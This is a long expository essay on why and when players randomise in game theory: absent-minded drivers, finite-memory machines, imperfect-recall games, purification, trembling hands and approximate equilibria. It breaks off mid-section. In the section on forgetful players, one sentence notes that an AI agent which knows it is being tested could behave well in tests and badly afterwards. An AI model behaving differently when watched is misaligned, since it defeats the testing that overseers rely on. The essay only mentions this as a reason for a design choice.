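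Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider at the bar and on the road, but deny that this creates a paradox. They argue that at a junction she controls only what she does there, and should take her behaviour at the other junction as given. Suppose she expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction. She is then at the first junction with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5. Exiting is worth 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, for an expected payoff of 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 at the first and 1 at the second, for an expected payoff of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two payoffs are equal, she has no reason to depart from her plan.

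She also has no reason to follow it. At the junction, exiting, continuing and tossing the coin are all worth 1.6 to her, so the indifference puzzle arises again with only one agent. Randomising is strictly better only when she compares complete plans at the bar. An agent therefore gains by randomising only if she can decide on a plan in advance and stick to it without a further incentive.

The figure of 3/5 is open to dispute. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that gives each possible trip its ordinary probability and divides it equally between the junctions on that trip, which would put the chance of being at the first junction at 2/3. The disagreement resembles the one about Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, remembers no earlier waking, and must say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2 and "thirders"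 answer 1/3. *Lost memories and useless coins* combines each of these positions with causal and evidential decision theory and finds four different solutions to the driver's problem.

None of this affects the comparison in the bar, where the best behaviour strategy is worth 4/3 and the best pure strategy 1. Piccione and Rubinstein call committing to that behaviour strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They question whether the driver has a coin at all. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver’s Paradox* (1997), they write that rationality is always relative to a given set of alternatives, and that "the availability of random elements is not at all obvious". The claim that an agent's options include mixtures is more contentious here than in the convexity argument, where adding mixtures did not change the best she could achieve.

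### Machines with a small memory

Icard argues that the driver's predicament, though it seems contrived, is a special case of a very common one, since every agent receives more information than she can store. His second rationale for randomising is that a chance device provably helps an agent with a finite memory, even if she can work out the best way to use that memory without effort.

His main example comes from work that Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover published in 1970 and 1971. A coin lands heads either 99 or 90 per cent of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. An agent watches the tosses and has to keep a current guess about which kind of coin it is. With enough memory, she could count the tails and become nearly certain. But suppose she has only two mental states, one for each guess, and moves between them according to her present state and the latest toss.

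The best deterministic rule is to start by guessing 99 per cent, switch to 90 per cent when the first tail appears, and stay there. If the coin is the 90 per cent one, this soon gives the right answer. But the 99 per cent coin also lands tails eventually, and after that the agent is always wrong. She is right about 68 per cent of the time after 100 tosses, about 57 per cent after 200, and barely more often than chance by 500.

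The best randomised rule differs only in that, when the agent is guessing 90 per cent and sees a head, she switches back to guessing 99 per cent with a probability of about 0.03. A long run of heads will therefore probably bring her back to 99 per cent, and such runs are much more likely with the 99 per cent coin. The 90 per cent coin will soon produce another tail, which returns her to guessing 90 per cent. After any number of tosses above a few dozen, she has at least a 77 per cent chance of being right. She cannot count the heads since the last tail, but randomising lets her switch after about thirty of them on average.

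Randomising helps only over long sequences, since Hellman and Cover define the best rule by how often it is right in the long run. After 50 tosses the deterministic machine is right about 80 per cent of the time and the randomised one about 78 per cent. But by 500 tosses every deterministic two-state machine is close to chance, so no mixture of them can reach 77 per cent either. Kuhn's theorem fails for these machines as it does for the driver.

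Isbell's result explains why. A two-state machine repeatedly meets the same situation and has no record of how many tosses have gone by, so it is absent-minded in the same sense as the driver. If it had a clock and could use a different rule at each toss, no situation would recur, and for a fixed number of tosses some deterministic rule would be at least as good as any randomised one. But a clock that can count to 500 needs much more memory than the machine has.

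A similar case arises if the driver in the stop sign example meets 35 signs, each with its own 10 per cent chance of a patrol. Suppose the wear from stopping compounds, so that stopping K times costs her 1.1 to the power K. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through three, at an expected cost of about 27.1, but to follow it she has to remember how many signs she has already driven through. If she remembers nothing, always stopping costs her 28.1 and always driving through costs 70. Driving through each sign with probability 0.1 costs about 27.4, so randomising recovers most of what she loses by forgetting.

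Icard's last example supports him less well. A restaurant owner wants to know how many different customers she has had in a year, but cannot keep a list. She can randomly choose a function that turns each customer's identity into a number between 0 and 1, keep only the smallest number so far, and estimate the total at the end of the year by dividing 1 by that number. The more distinct customers there have been, the smaller the number is likely to be, and repeat visits do not change it. No deterministic method with so little memory gives even a rough answer for every possible pattern of visits.

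However, the owner randomises only once, at the start, and then follows a fixed rule. If she assigns a probability to every pattern of visits, the convexity argument applies, and at least one of the fixed rules is as accurate on average as the random choice among them. Randomising helps her only if she wants a guarantee that holds even for the worst pattern. So this example is more like the urn than the absent-minded driver.

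### Players that forget by design

Computer scientists have recently taken up the problem of the forgetful agent. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that perfect recall is no safer an assumption for artificial agents than for people, because designers often have reasons to make a program forget. Privacy rules may forbid it to keep data about individuals. Poker programs have discarded unimportant details of earlier play so that they could model the present situation in more detail. Developers who test an agent in simulation may need it not to know whether it has been in the same situation before, since otherwise it could behave well in the tests and badly afterwards.

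Forgetting can also leave a game with more than one player without a Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty shoot-out in which the kicker chooses left or right once before the whistle and again just before she kicks, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. If her two choices differ, she fails. If they match, the game becomes matching pennies with the goalkeeper. As in that game, neither player can favour one side in equilibrium. But if the kicker makes two separate fair tosses, her choices differ half the time, and she would do better to choose the same side both times. The goalkeeper would then jump to that side, so this is not an equilibrium either.

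The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which the kicker draws "left both times" or "right both times" with equal probability. Nash's existence theorem still holds for players who can draw a complete plan and follow it. But this kicker would have to remember the result of her draw, and by assumption she forgets it. For the same reason, *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) rejects mixed strategies for such games and treats behaviour strategies as the standard choice. Fresh randomness at each decision helps the absent-minded driver, who needs to act differently on two occasions, but harms the kicker, who needs to act the same way both times.

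Finding the best probabilities can also be very hard. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, explain that choosing an optimal strategy for a forgetful agent is equivalent to finding the highest point of a polynomial, and that each extra visit to an indistinguishable decision can raise its degree. In one of their examples, the driver's road has three junctions. Leaving at the third is worth 10, staying on to the end is worth 1, and leaving earlier is worth nothing. If she continues at each junction with probability c, her expected utility is 10c²(1 − c) + c³. This is greatest when c is 20/27, where it is about 1.83, compared with 1 for the best pure strategy.

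A curve like this is easy to draw, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Tewolde and colleagues built 61 test problems, including ones that model privacy restrictions and the testing of agents in simulation, and found that a leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny ones. They therefore looked for strategies that no single deviation would improve, assuming the agent acts as planned everywhere else. Aumann, Hart and Perry would have the driver apply the same test at a junction. Regret matching, a family of methods that shift probability towards actions that would have done better, found such strategies far faster than standard techniques.

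Every optimal strategy passes this test, but so do some poor ones. Piccione and Rubinstein give the example of a decision maker who has to match an earlier choice that she has forgotten. Choosing right both times is best. But if she expects to choose left on the other occasion, she will choose left on this one too, because she can't do better by changing only one choice.

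## Mixed strategies as beliefs and as hidden differences between players

A player who remembers everything, and whose opponent cannot observe her strategy, has little reason to randomise. Since the 1970s, some game theorists have held that such players don't. In their view, each player takes a definite action, and the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium describe someone else's uncertainty about that action. The uncertain person may be another player, who has beliefs about the action, or the theorist, who has left some private difference between players out of the model.

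### Equilibrium in beliefs

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) ask what players must know for their beliefs to form an equilibrium. They call the probabilities a player assigns to the others' actions her conjecture. In uneven matching pennies, the row player's conjecture is q, now her degree of belief that the column player will show heads, and his conjecture about her is p. A player is rational if she maximises expected utility given her conjecture. She knows something if she gives it probability 1, and the players mutually know something if each knows it.

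They prove that if each of two players knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

Uneven matching pennies shows how the proof works. Suppose the column player thinks the row player might show either side. He knows that she is rational, what her payoffs are and what she believes about him, so he can give each side a positive probability only if it is a best response to her belief q. Both sides are best responses only if q is 1/3. She then gives positive probability to both of his actions, so by the same reasoning p must also be 1/3.

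He cannot be certain of what she will do, either. If he were certain that she would show heads, heads would have to be her best response to q, which requires her to think him at least 1/3 likely to show heads. But she knows what he believes, and a rational column player who is certain she will show heads shows tails. Certainty about tails leads to a similar contradiction.

Mutual knowledge is much weaker than common knowledge, which also requires everyone to know that everyone knows, and so on without end. Many theorists had linked Nash equilibrium to common knowledge, including Rubinstein in 1991 and both Aumann and Brandenburger in earlier work, but the theorem doesn't require common knowledge when there are only two players.

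The conditions are still demanding, because each player has to know what the other thinks. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her, though they don't want to make too much of this story. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players who know very little may reach an equilibrium by accident.

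### What equilibrium no longer predicts

The belief reading removes the original form of the indifference puzzle. If q is 1/3, the row player is indifferent between heads and tails and may pick either for any reason or none. She doesn't need a reason to show heads with probability exactly 1/3, because that probability is the column player's belief about what she will do.

It is harder to explain why he should have that particular belief. He knows she is indifferent, but her indifference does not make tails twice as likely as heads. The theorem shows only that any other belief would conflict with what the two players know about each other. Aumann and Brandenburger call their approach descriptive, meaning that it records what players do and believe without explaining why.

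Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, object that on this reading equilibrium predicts only that each player will choose some best response to the equilibrium beliefs, not which one. In uneven matching pennies, all four outcomes meet that condition. The row players who chose heads 65 per cent of the time could all have held the equilibrium belief about their opponents, so their choices alone are not evidence against it.

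The belief reading also removes the forecast about the soldier on night guard. If he literally randomises, he still sleeps half the time when the punishment is harsher. On the belief reading, the officer still thinks the soldier is as likely as not to be asleep, but a commander can't learn from this how often soldiers actually sleep.

Rubinstein might not consider this a failure, since he sees game theory as a study of the concepts people use to reason about conflict rather than an attempt to predict behaviour. He endorses the view that an equilibrium strategy describes a player's plan of action and the considerations that make it optimal. Those considerations include the player's beliefs about her opponent. But anyone who wants to forecast tax evasion or penalty kicks needs a theory that predicts how often people take each action.

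### Three or more players

With three players, two of them may have different conjectures about the third, and it is then unclear which one should count as his mixed strategy. Even if they agree, their beliefs may not form an equilibrium. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin play ordinary matching pennies while a third player, Matt, decides whether to bet on the result. Betting gets him 3 if the pennies match and nothing if they differ, while not betting gets him 2.

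Everyone thinks that Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to show either side. If their choices are independent, the pennies match half the time, the bet is worth 1.5, and Matt should decline it. But Matt believes that some link between the two choices makes the pennies match three times in four. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it, as the other two expect. All three are rational, they have common knowledge of one another's conjectures, and no two of them disagree about the third. Yet their beliefs about each player, taken separately, do not form a Nash equilibrium.

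For games like this, Aumann and Brandenburger add two conditions. The players must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. They must also have common knowledge of their conjectures, although mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of everyone's rationality is still enough. It follows that the players agree in their conjectures about each player, treat the others' actions as independent, and have conjectures that form a Nash equilibrium. Both conditions are necessary. Even with a common prior, Matt may take the bet if the players know one another's conjectures but lack common knowledge of them.

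Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption of a common prior controversial. A theorist could instead assume that players agree about one another and treat the others' actions as independent, and mutual knowledge would then be enough. But Aumann and Brandenburger find independence a dubious assumption when players' probabilities are subjective. Tossing separate coins would make players' actions independent, but a theorist who interprets mixed strategies as beliefs has to argue for independence.

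### Harsanyi's private bonuses

In 1973 John Harsanyi proposed a reason why the column player might expect heads one time in three. He assumed that players never know one another's payoffs exactly, because those payoffs fluctuate slightly. The fluctuation in a player's own payoffs gives her a reason to prefer one action, but she appears to be mixing to anyone who can't see that fluctuation. Game theorists call this purification, because pure strategies replace the mixture.

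Suppose that in uneven matching pennies each player gets a small private bonus for showing heads, r for the row player and c for the column player. The bonuses are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between −ε and ε, where a negative value is a penalty. Each player knows their own bonus but only the distribution of the other's.

Heads now earns the row player 2q + r, and tails earns her 1 − q. She therefore shows heads if

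r > 1 − 3q.

Heads earns the column player c − 2p, and tails earns him −(1 − p), so he shows heads if

c > 3p − 1.

Each rule is a pure strategy with a cut-off, above which the player shows heads. The chance that a bonus exceeds a cut-off k is (ε − k)/(2ε), so the two frequencies must satisfy

p = (ε − 1 + 3q)/(2ε) and q = (ε + 1 − 3p)/(2ε).

Solving these together gives

p = (3 + ε + 2ε²)/(9 + 4ε²) and q = (3 − ε + 2ε²)/(9 + 4ε²).

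| Largest bonus (ε) | Row player's cut-off | How often she shows heads | Column player's cut-off | How often he shows heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.345 | 0.035 | 0.323 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.334 | 0.0034 | 0.332 |

When ε is 0.1, the row player strictly prefers heads if her bonus is above 0.031 and tails if it is below. She is indifferent only if her bonus is exactly at the cut-off, which has probability zero. The column player can't see her bonus, so he should expect heads about 34.5 per cent of the time.

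As ε shrinks, both frequencies tend to 1/3, even if some bonuses are likelier than others. The row player's cut-off, 1 − 3q, must lie between −ε and ε, because otherwise she would always show the same side and the column player would exploit it. So q must be within ε/3 of 1/3, and the same argument applies to p. However, the bonuses must vary continuously. If each player's bonus could only be ε or −ε, with equal chances, a cut-off rule could produce heads with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, but not 1/3.

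Harsanyi proved that nearly all mixed equilibria are limits of pure equilibria in games with small, independent disturbances to the payoffs. He was answering the complaint that mixed equilibria are unstable because a player can depart from her mixture without lowering her expected payoff. In the disturbed game, departing from the cut-off rule does lower her expected payoff, and the players produce roughly the right frequencies without trying to. They always do what they prefer, unlike players who choose the wrong action by mistake. In *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, the private difference is how likely each player thinks it is that her opponent will discover her strategy, rather than a bonus.

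Players can also base their choices on private information that doesn't affect their payoffs. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) shows that, under relatively weak conditions on the players' information, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a pure one and hardly change anyone's expected payoff, whatever the others do. For example, if only the row player can see the second hand of a clock, she could show heads whenever it is in the first third of the dial. She would then show heads a third of the time, as her mixed strategy requires, but she would have no reason to follow the clock, since she is still indifferent between heads and tails.

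### Shares of a population

The hidden differences may instead lie between people who each always take the same action. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a game in which each player is drawn from a large population, and the equilibrium probabilities are the shares of that population that take each action. A third of the row population would always show heads, and the rest tails. Osborne notes that this is equivalent to a steady state in which every member mixes with the same probabilities. The players don't have to reason, so the idea could apply to animals or even flowers.

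The theorist still has to explain why the shares stay constant, since every member of the row population does equally well. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a game like rock-paper-scissors in which both players get a small reward when they tie. In the only equilibrium, each action has a probability of one third. But a few mutants that always play rock would do as well as everyone else against the rest of the population, and better than everyone else against other mutants, so natural selection would not eliminate them.

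A large number of players can also make randomising unnecessary within a single game. Wooders, Cartwright and Selten (2001) show that, with enough players, any mixed equilibrium can be used to construct an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching. There is also such an equilibrium in which most players choose the same strategy as others with similar attributes.

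### Objections to hidden differences

Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that people base deliberate choices on private information they consider irrelevant, such as the position of a clock's hand, because people usually give reasons for what they do. Harsanyi's theory avoids this objection because a bonus gives a player a slight reason for their choice.

They also argue that behaviour of this kind would be fragile. If a manager's decisions depend on what he eats for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs may alter how often he takes each action, and the people who deal with him will then have wrong beliefs about him. A version of this objection applies to Harsanyi's players. Suppose ε is 0.1 and all the row player's possible bonuses rise by 0.05. If the column player doesn't notice and she keeps her old cut-off, she will show heads almost 60 per cent of the time instead of 34.5. If both players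 know about the change and adjust to it, she will show heads 34.6 per cent of the time, and he will reduce his own frequency from 32.3 to 30.6 per cent. The equilibrium frequencies are therefore fairly robust, but the players need very accurate beliefs about one another to reach them, and the beliefs must be more accurate when the bonuses are smaller.

Osborne and Rubinstein's remaining complaint is that economists who use a mixed equilibrium to explain, for example, firms' prices should identify the unmodelled factors the firms respond to and show that those factors vary enough to produce the equilibrium, but rarely do. This is a fair criticism of many applications, although it doesn't affect Harsanyi's theorem. Rubinstein also holds that a good model should include the relevant factors as the decision makers perceive them, and an unspecified disturbance does not meet that standard.

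The theorem has exceptions, which almost any small change in the payoffs would remove. Suppose a player has two actions that always give everyone the same payoffs. If she uses either in an equilibrium, she could divide their combined probability between them in any way and the result would still be an equilibrium. But if she privately receives a bonus or a penalty for one of them, and the two are equally likely, she will use both actions equally often. To get a division of one third to two thirds, a bonus must be more likely than a penalty, or the reverse, so no single set of disturbances can produce every equilibrium. Such ties are common in games with several moves, where two plans may differ only in what the player would do in a situation that both plans prevent.

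Other exceptions involve weakly dominated actions, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. A player's equilibrium mixture may include such an action if her opponent never makes the move that would make it worse. Once his payoffs fluctuate, he may occasionally make that move, and her expected loss may then be larger than any bonus she could get. In that case she never uses the action, and purification fails.

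Harsanyi also needs the disturbances to be independent. If both players' bonuses depended on the weather, each could learn something about the other's bonus from her own. The column player could then partly predict what the row player would do.

### Players with no secrets

Purification works only if the differences are private. Suppose the row player's bonus is 0.05, the column player's is zero, and each can see the other's. They are again playing a game with known payoffs and no pure equilibrium. In its mixed equilibrium, the column player shows heads with probability 0.317, which leaves the row player indifferent, and she shows heads with probability 1/3, which leaves him indifferent. The bonus changes the probabilities slightly, but it doesn't solve the indifference puzzle, since neither player has a reason to choose these probabilities over any others.

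Aumann and Brandenburger's first observation shows why complete openness is a problem. If all the players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others will do, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, because each action is a best response to the others' actions. Uneven matching pennies has no equilibrium in definite actions, so two rational players who know their own payoffs cannot both know what the other will do.

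If two players could each work out every fact that determines the other's action, neither would have any uncertainty for the probabilities to describe. This problem arises for perfect reasoners who have all the same information, or for programs that can read each other's code, but people usually know too little about one another for it to matter. Both players can remain rational only if at least one cannot predict the other, because of a private fact, a random draw or deliberation that never settles on an action.

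Aumann and Brandenburger rely on such a draw themselves when they show that their conditions can hold for any Nash equilibrium. They let each player randomise independently, as in the literal reading, and treat each possible result as a different type of that player, who takes a definite action. The random draw makes the other players uncertain which type they face.

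## Exact mixing as the limit of errors, approximation and scarce randomness

A player can base her action on a private random draw only if she can produce the right probabilities. Real players make mistakes, a coin yields only some probabilities directly, and randomising takes effort. On the fourth view of mixed strategies, exact mixing is a simplification, and it is harmless if the theory's conclusions nearly hold for players who fall slightly short of it. Whether they do depends on how the players fall short. Rounding the probabilities lowers their payoffs very little, but a game can have no exact equilibrium if randomising reduces payoffs even slightly, and a player who runs out of random draws in a long zero-sum game loses a steady amount per round.

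### Slips of the hand

In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed treating perfect execution as the limiting case of play with occasional slips, in which a player intends one action but takes another, as if her hand had trembled. In the game below, two partners each choose whether to guard against the other or trust them.

| | Column player: guard | Column player: trust |
|---|---|---|
| Row player: guard | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
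| Row player: trust | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to guard, and also for both to trust. If the column player is certain to trust, the row player gets 2 whatever she does, so she has no reason to switch from trusting to guarding. But if he guards by mistake one time in a hundred, trusting earns her 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, while guarding earns her 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.99. Guarding is better however rare his mistakes are, so mutual trust is an equilibrium only if neither player ever makes one.

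To apply Selten's test, a theorist requires every player to give each pure strategy at least some small probability, finds an equilibrium under that restriction, and lets the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if the restricted equilibria approach it for at least one way of shrinking the minimums. Every finite game has such an equilibrium. In this game, only the equilibrium in which both players guard and get 1 each is trembling-hand perfect, so the possibility of mistakes halves their payoff even though they almost never make any.

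In a game with several moves, a slip might replace a player's whole plan or, as seems more likely, only a single move. The test of whether an equilibrium survives small chances of a slip therefore has two versions, which parallel the distinction between mixed and behaviour strategies. An equilibrium can pass either version and fail the other.

Selten's test does not resolve the indifference puzzle. In uneven matching pennies, each player already shows both sides with substantial probability, so requiring each side to have a probability of at least 1 per cent does not change the equilibrium. The equilibrium passes the test, and the row player is still indifferent between the two sides.

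A stricter test, which Roger Myerson proposed in 1978, can single out an exact mixture. Suppose one player hides her penny heads up or tails up, and the other can either grab it or guess which side is up, winning it if he is right. He will grab it, so it makes no difference how she hides it, and every mixture of hers passes Selten's test. Myerson added the requirement that a worse mistake be far less likely than a less serious one. If she hides the penny heads up more often than not, guessing tails is his worse mistake, so on the rare occasions when he guesses, he will nearly always guess heads. She would then do better to hide it tails up. The same argument rules out favouring tails, so she must choose each side with a probability of exactly 1/2 to pass Myerson's test.

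### Noisy choices

In Selten's and Myerson's tests, the errors disappear in the limit. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (1995) kept them in a model they called quantal response equilibrium. In its logit version, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's expected utility and λ, the precision, measures how sensitive she is to differences in utility. If λ is zero, she chooses every action with equal probability, and as λ grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best one. She calculates her expected utilities from how often the other player actually chooses each action, errors included.

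In uneven matching pennies, heads is worth 3q − 1 more than tails to the row player and 1 − 3p more to the column player. The two frequencies must therefore satisfy

p = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(3q − 1))) and q = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(1 − 3p))).

| Precision (λ) | How often she shows heads | How often he shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.336 | 0.331 |

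Both frequencies tend to 1/3. At low precision she shows heads slightly more than half the time, because she is drawn to the larger prize and he has not yet learned to avoid it consistently. At a precision of 3, tails is worth about 0.10 more to her than heads, but she still shows heads 43 per cent of the time.

These players do not need a chance device. The difference in utility determines each frequency, so nobody has to be exactly indifferent and the indifference puzzle does not arise. However, the model replaces a claim about rational choice with a claim about how mistakes are distributed, and λ has to be estimated from behaviour. An observer could not distinguish this noise from Harsanyi's hidden differences by frequencies alone, since private bonuses with a suitable bell-shaped distribution would produce the same frequencies.

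The model does not fit every departure from equilibrium. Whatever the value of λ, it predicts that the row player will show heads at most about 54 per cent of the time, but the figure in Osborne and Rubinstein's data is 65 per cent. Logit players choose the better side more often than the worse one, but those row players did not.

### Irrational probabilities and fair coins

Even players who never make mistakes have to produce the right probabilities. Orzech and Rinard (2023) note in *Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria* that a two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. The conditions that make a player indifferent are linear in the opponent's probabilities when there are two players, but with three players they contain products of two opponents' probabilities, and solving them may require square roots.

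Suppose three people are each deciding whether to go to a bar that is unpleasant only when all three are there. Going is worth 1 if at most one of the others goes and −1 if both do, and staying at home is worth 0. If everyone goes with probability x, each is indifferent between going and staying at home when 1 − 2x² = 0, so x is 1/√2, or about 0.707. The game also has equilibria without irrational probabilities, in which two particular people go and the third stays at home. In some games, however, every equilibrium requires irrational probabilities. Nash's three-player poker is the classic example, and *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) constructs a game with three players and two actions each in which the only equilibrium requires everyone to use irrational probabilities. In another such game, from *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities* (2025),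 the probabilities involve √13. The same paper proves that any game of this size with integer payoffs has an equilibrium whose probabilities can be written using nothing more complicated than square roots.

A fair coin can produce even these probabilities. To show heads with probability 1/3, the row player writes 1/3 in binary, as 0.010101…, and flips a coin marked 0 on one side and 1 on the other. She compares each flip with the corresponding digit and stops at the first one that differs. If the flip is lower than the digit she shows heads, and if it is higher she shows tails. She therefore shows heads exactly when she stops at an even-numbered flip, which has probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The method works for any computable probability, meaning one whose digits a program can calculate to any length, because she only needs each digit when she reaches it.

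Each flip has an even chance of ending the procedure, so it takes two flips on average. No method can do better. According to a formula of Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao, given in *Optimal Discrete Uniform Generation from Coin Flips, and Applications* (2013), an outcome with probability x contributes at least

{x} + {2x}/2 + {4x}/4 + {8x}/8 + …

to the average number of flips, where the braces mean the fractional part. For heads and tails together, the two fractional parts sum to 1 in every term unless the binary expansion of the probability terminates, so the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

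However, no fixed number of flips guarantees that she will finish. Halpern and Pass (2014) explain why in *Algorithmic Rationality*. After T flips there are 2^T equally likely sequences. If m of them lead to heads, the probability of heads is m/2^T, which can never equal 1/3. If she has to stop after 20 flips, she will still be undecided less than one time in a million, but her mixture will not exactly match the equilibrium.

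She also needs memory to store the probabilities. Orzech and Rinard describe a game with eight actions each, in which the first player wins only by matching the second, so the second must choose all eight actions equally often to keep the first indifferent. The second player's payoffs are less regular, so the first player must use probabilities of 6/34, 2/34, 3/34, 1/34, 4/34, 5/34, 4/34 and 9/34. In larger games of this kind with n actions, the first player's common denominator grows exponentially with n, while the second player's is only n. Orzech and Rinard conclude that the ability to play any mixed strategy is not a trivial assumption. The number of digits in the first player's denominator grows only in proportion to n, however, so the whole list needs space of the order of n², which a computer could easily provide for a game with thousands of actions.

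A method that uses few flips may need a lot of memory, or the reverse. *Efficient Rejection Sampling in the Entropy-Optimal Range* (2025) presents a sampler for rational probabilities that needs little memory and stays within two flips of the theoretical minimum on average.

### Approximate equilibrium

A player who truncates her probabilities usually gives up very little. Suppose both players of uneven matching pennies show heads with probability 0.34. The row player could gain 0.013 by always showing heads, and the column player could save 0.007 by always showing tails. Neither player can gain more than 0.014 by changing only her own strategy, so this is an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, with ε = 0.014.

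Approximate equilibria can also be much simpler than exact ones. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved in 2003 that every two-player game with n actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses at most on the order of (log n)/ε² actions. Raising n from a thousand to a million only doubles this bound, while halving ε quadruples it.

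Their proof starts from an exact equilibrium and draws k actions at random from each player's mixture. Each player then chooses among their sampled actions with equal probability, counting repeats. If k is large enough, every action's average payoff against the sample is probably close to its average payoff against the full mixture, so some pair of samples must leave neither player with much to gain by switching actions. Choosing k to be a power of two lets each player pick an action with a fixed number of fair coin flips, so the procedure is certain to finish.

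Orzech and Rinard report that two actions per player are enough if players tolerate ε = 1/2, but that guaranteeing any smaller ε requires a number of actions that grows with log n. At ε = 1/2, a player could still gain as much as half the entire range of payoffs by switching strategy, so the result is barely an equilibrium.

A recent example comes from the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their armies among several battlefields. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) gives an exact method of mixing for a class of these games, but the method requires drawing a real number from a continuous range. Replacing that draw with a limited number of random bits produces an ε-equilibrium, and each halving of ε requires only a constant number of extra bits.

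Orzech and Rinard object that truncation doesn't remove the need for exact probabilities, since a player has to know them before she can shorten them. She could look for an approximate equilibrium directly, but no efficient general method for finding one is known, and in games with many players this is true even for quite large values of ε. The objection is about finding an equilibrium, though, so it applies equally to players who can mix perfectly.

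### Little to gain, but far from equilibrium

If every player's probabilities are close enough to those of an exact equilibrium, nobody has much to gain by deviating, because expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities. But players who have little to gain by deviating may still be far from any exact equilibrium. Halpern and Pass use a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player −5. If they play exactly 100 rounds, they defect in every round of every Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that each player cooperates until the other defects, and defects from then on. They then cooperate in all 100 rounds, although the most either could gain by deviating is 2, by defecting in the last round, which is an average of 0.02 a round.

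So players can be in an approximate equilibrium without behaving roughly as the exact theory predicts. In an ε-equilibrium, a player can also take a very bad action, provided she takes it rarely enough. A stricter version, the well-supported approximate equilibrium, requires every action she uses to have an expected payoff within ε of the best available.

Halpern and Pass argue that approximate equilibria deserve to be taken seriously in their own right because changing strategy takes effort. If that effort lowers a player's payoff by slightly more than ε, nobody will switch for a gain of ε, and the approximate equilibrium becomes an exact equilibrium of the game whose payoffs include the effort. The argument is most convincing when players receive a ready-made strategy, such as a program they can download, and would have to write any alternative themselves.

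### When randomising costs more than acting

Halpern and Pass let players choose computer programs instead of strategies, and subtract a penalty for running the program from the player's payoff. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The penalty is 1 for a program that always makes the same move and 2 for one that randomises.

This game has no Nash equilibrium. By the argument from averages, some definite move always earns at least as much as any mixture. Here the definite move also carries a smaller penalty, so a player who randomises can gain by switching to it. But if neither player randomises, at least one can gain by switching to the move that beats the other's.

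Any extra loss of payoff from randomising, however small, would have the same effect. If that loss is c and both players choose each move with probability one third, either could gain exactly c by switching to a definite move, so they are in an approximate equilibrium with ε = c. When c is small, exact equilibrium disappears but very little else changes. In Halpern and Pass's example, c equals the prize for winning, so the approximation is worthless.

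Charging for computing time alone can have the same effect. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and later ones are not. One way to choose equally among the three moves is to flip a coin twice, assign a move to each of three results, and start again if both flips are tails. This takes 8/3 flips on average, but there is no limit on how long it may run. No program that always finishes within the free steps can give each move a probability of exactly 1/3, so the game again has no equilibrium. If both players stop after 10,000 flips and play rock when every flip was tails, their strategies are extremely close to an equilibrium.

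Halpern and Pass prove that if randomising is free, an equilibrium exists whenever the players choose from finitely many deterministic programs, or randomise among them, in a game whose payoffs and probabilities are computable. The proof needs more than Nash's theorem, because an equilibrium might require probabilities that no program can calculate. They show that at least one equilibrium has computable probabilities, which a program can produce with coin flips, one digit at a time. They add that a theorist who interprets mixed strategies as beliefs can treat randomising as free, because no player then actually randomises.

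A player may also prefer to randomise because computation takes time. Suppose she has to decide quickly whether a large number is prime. A randomised test may finish in time and be almost always right, while every deterministic test is too slow. She then strictly prefers to randomise. The argument from averages rules out such a preference only when every definite plan is equally easy to compute.

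### Repeated games with too few coins

Randomness may also be limited even when using it doesn't lower a player's payoff. In n rounds of ordinary matching pennies, where the winner of each round gains 1 and the loser loses 1, the only equilibrium is for each player to flip a fair coin every round, using n flips. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) study the game when players have fewer than n flips.

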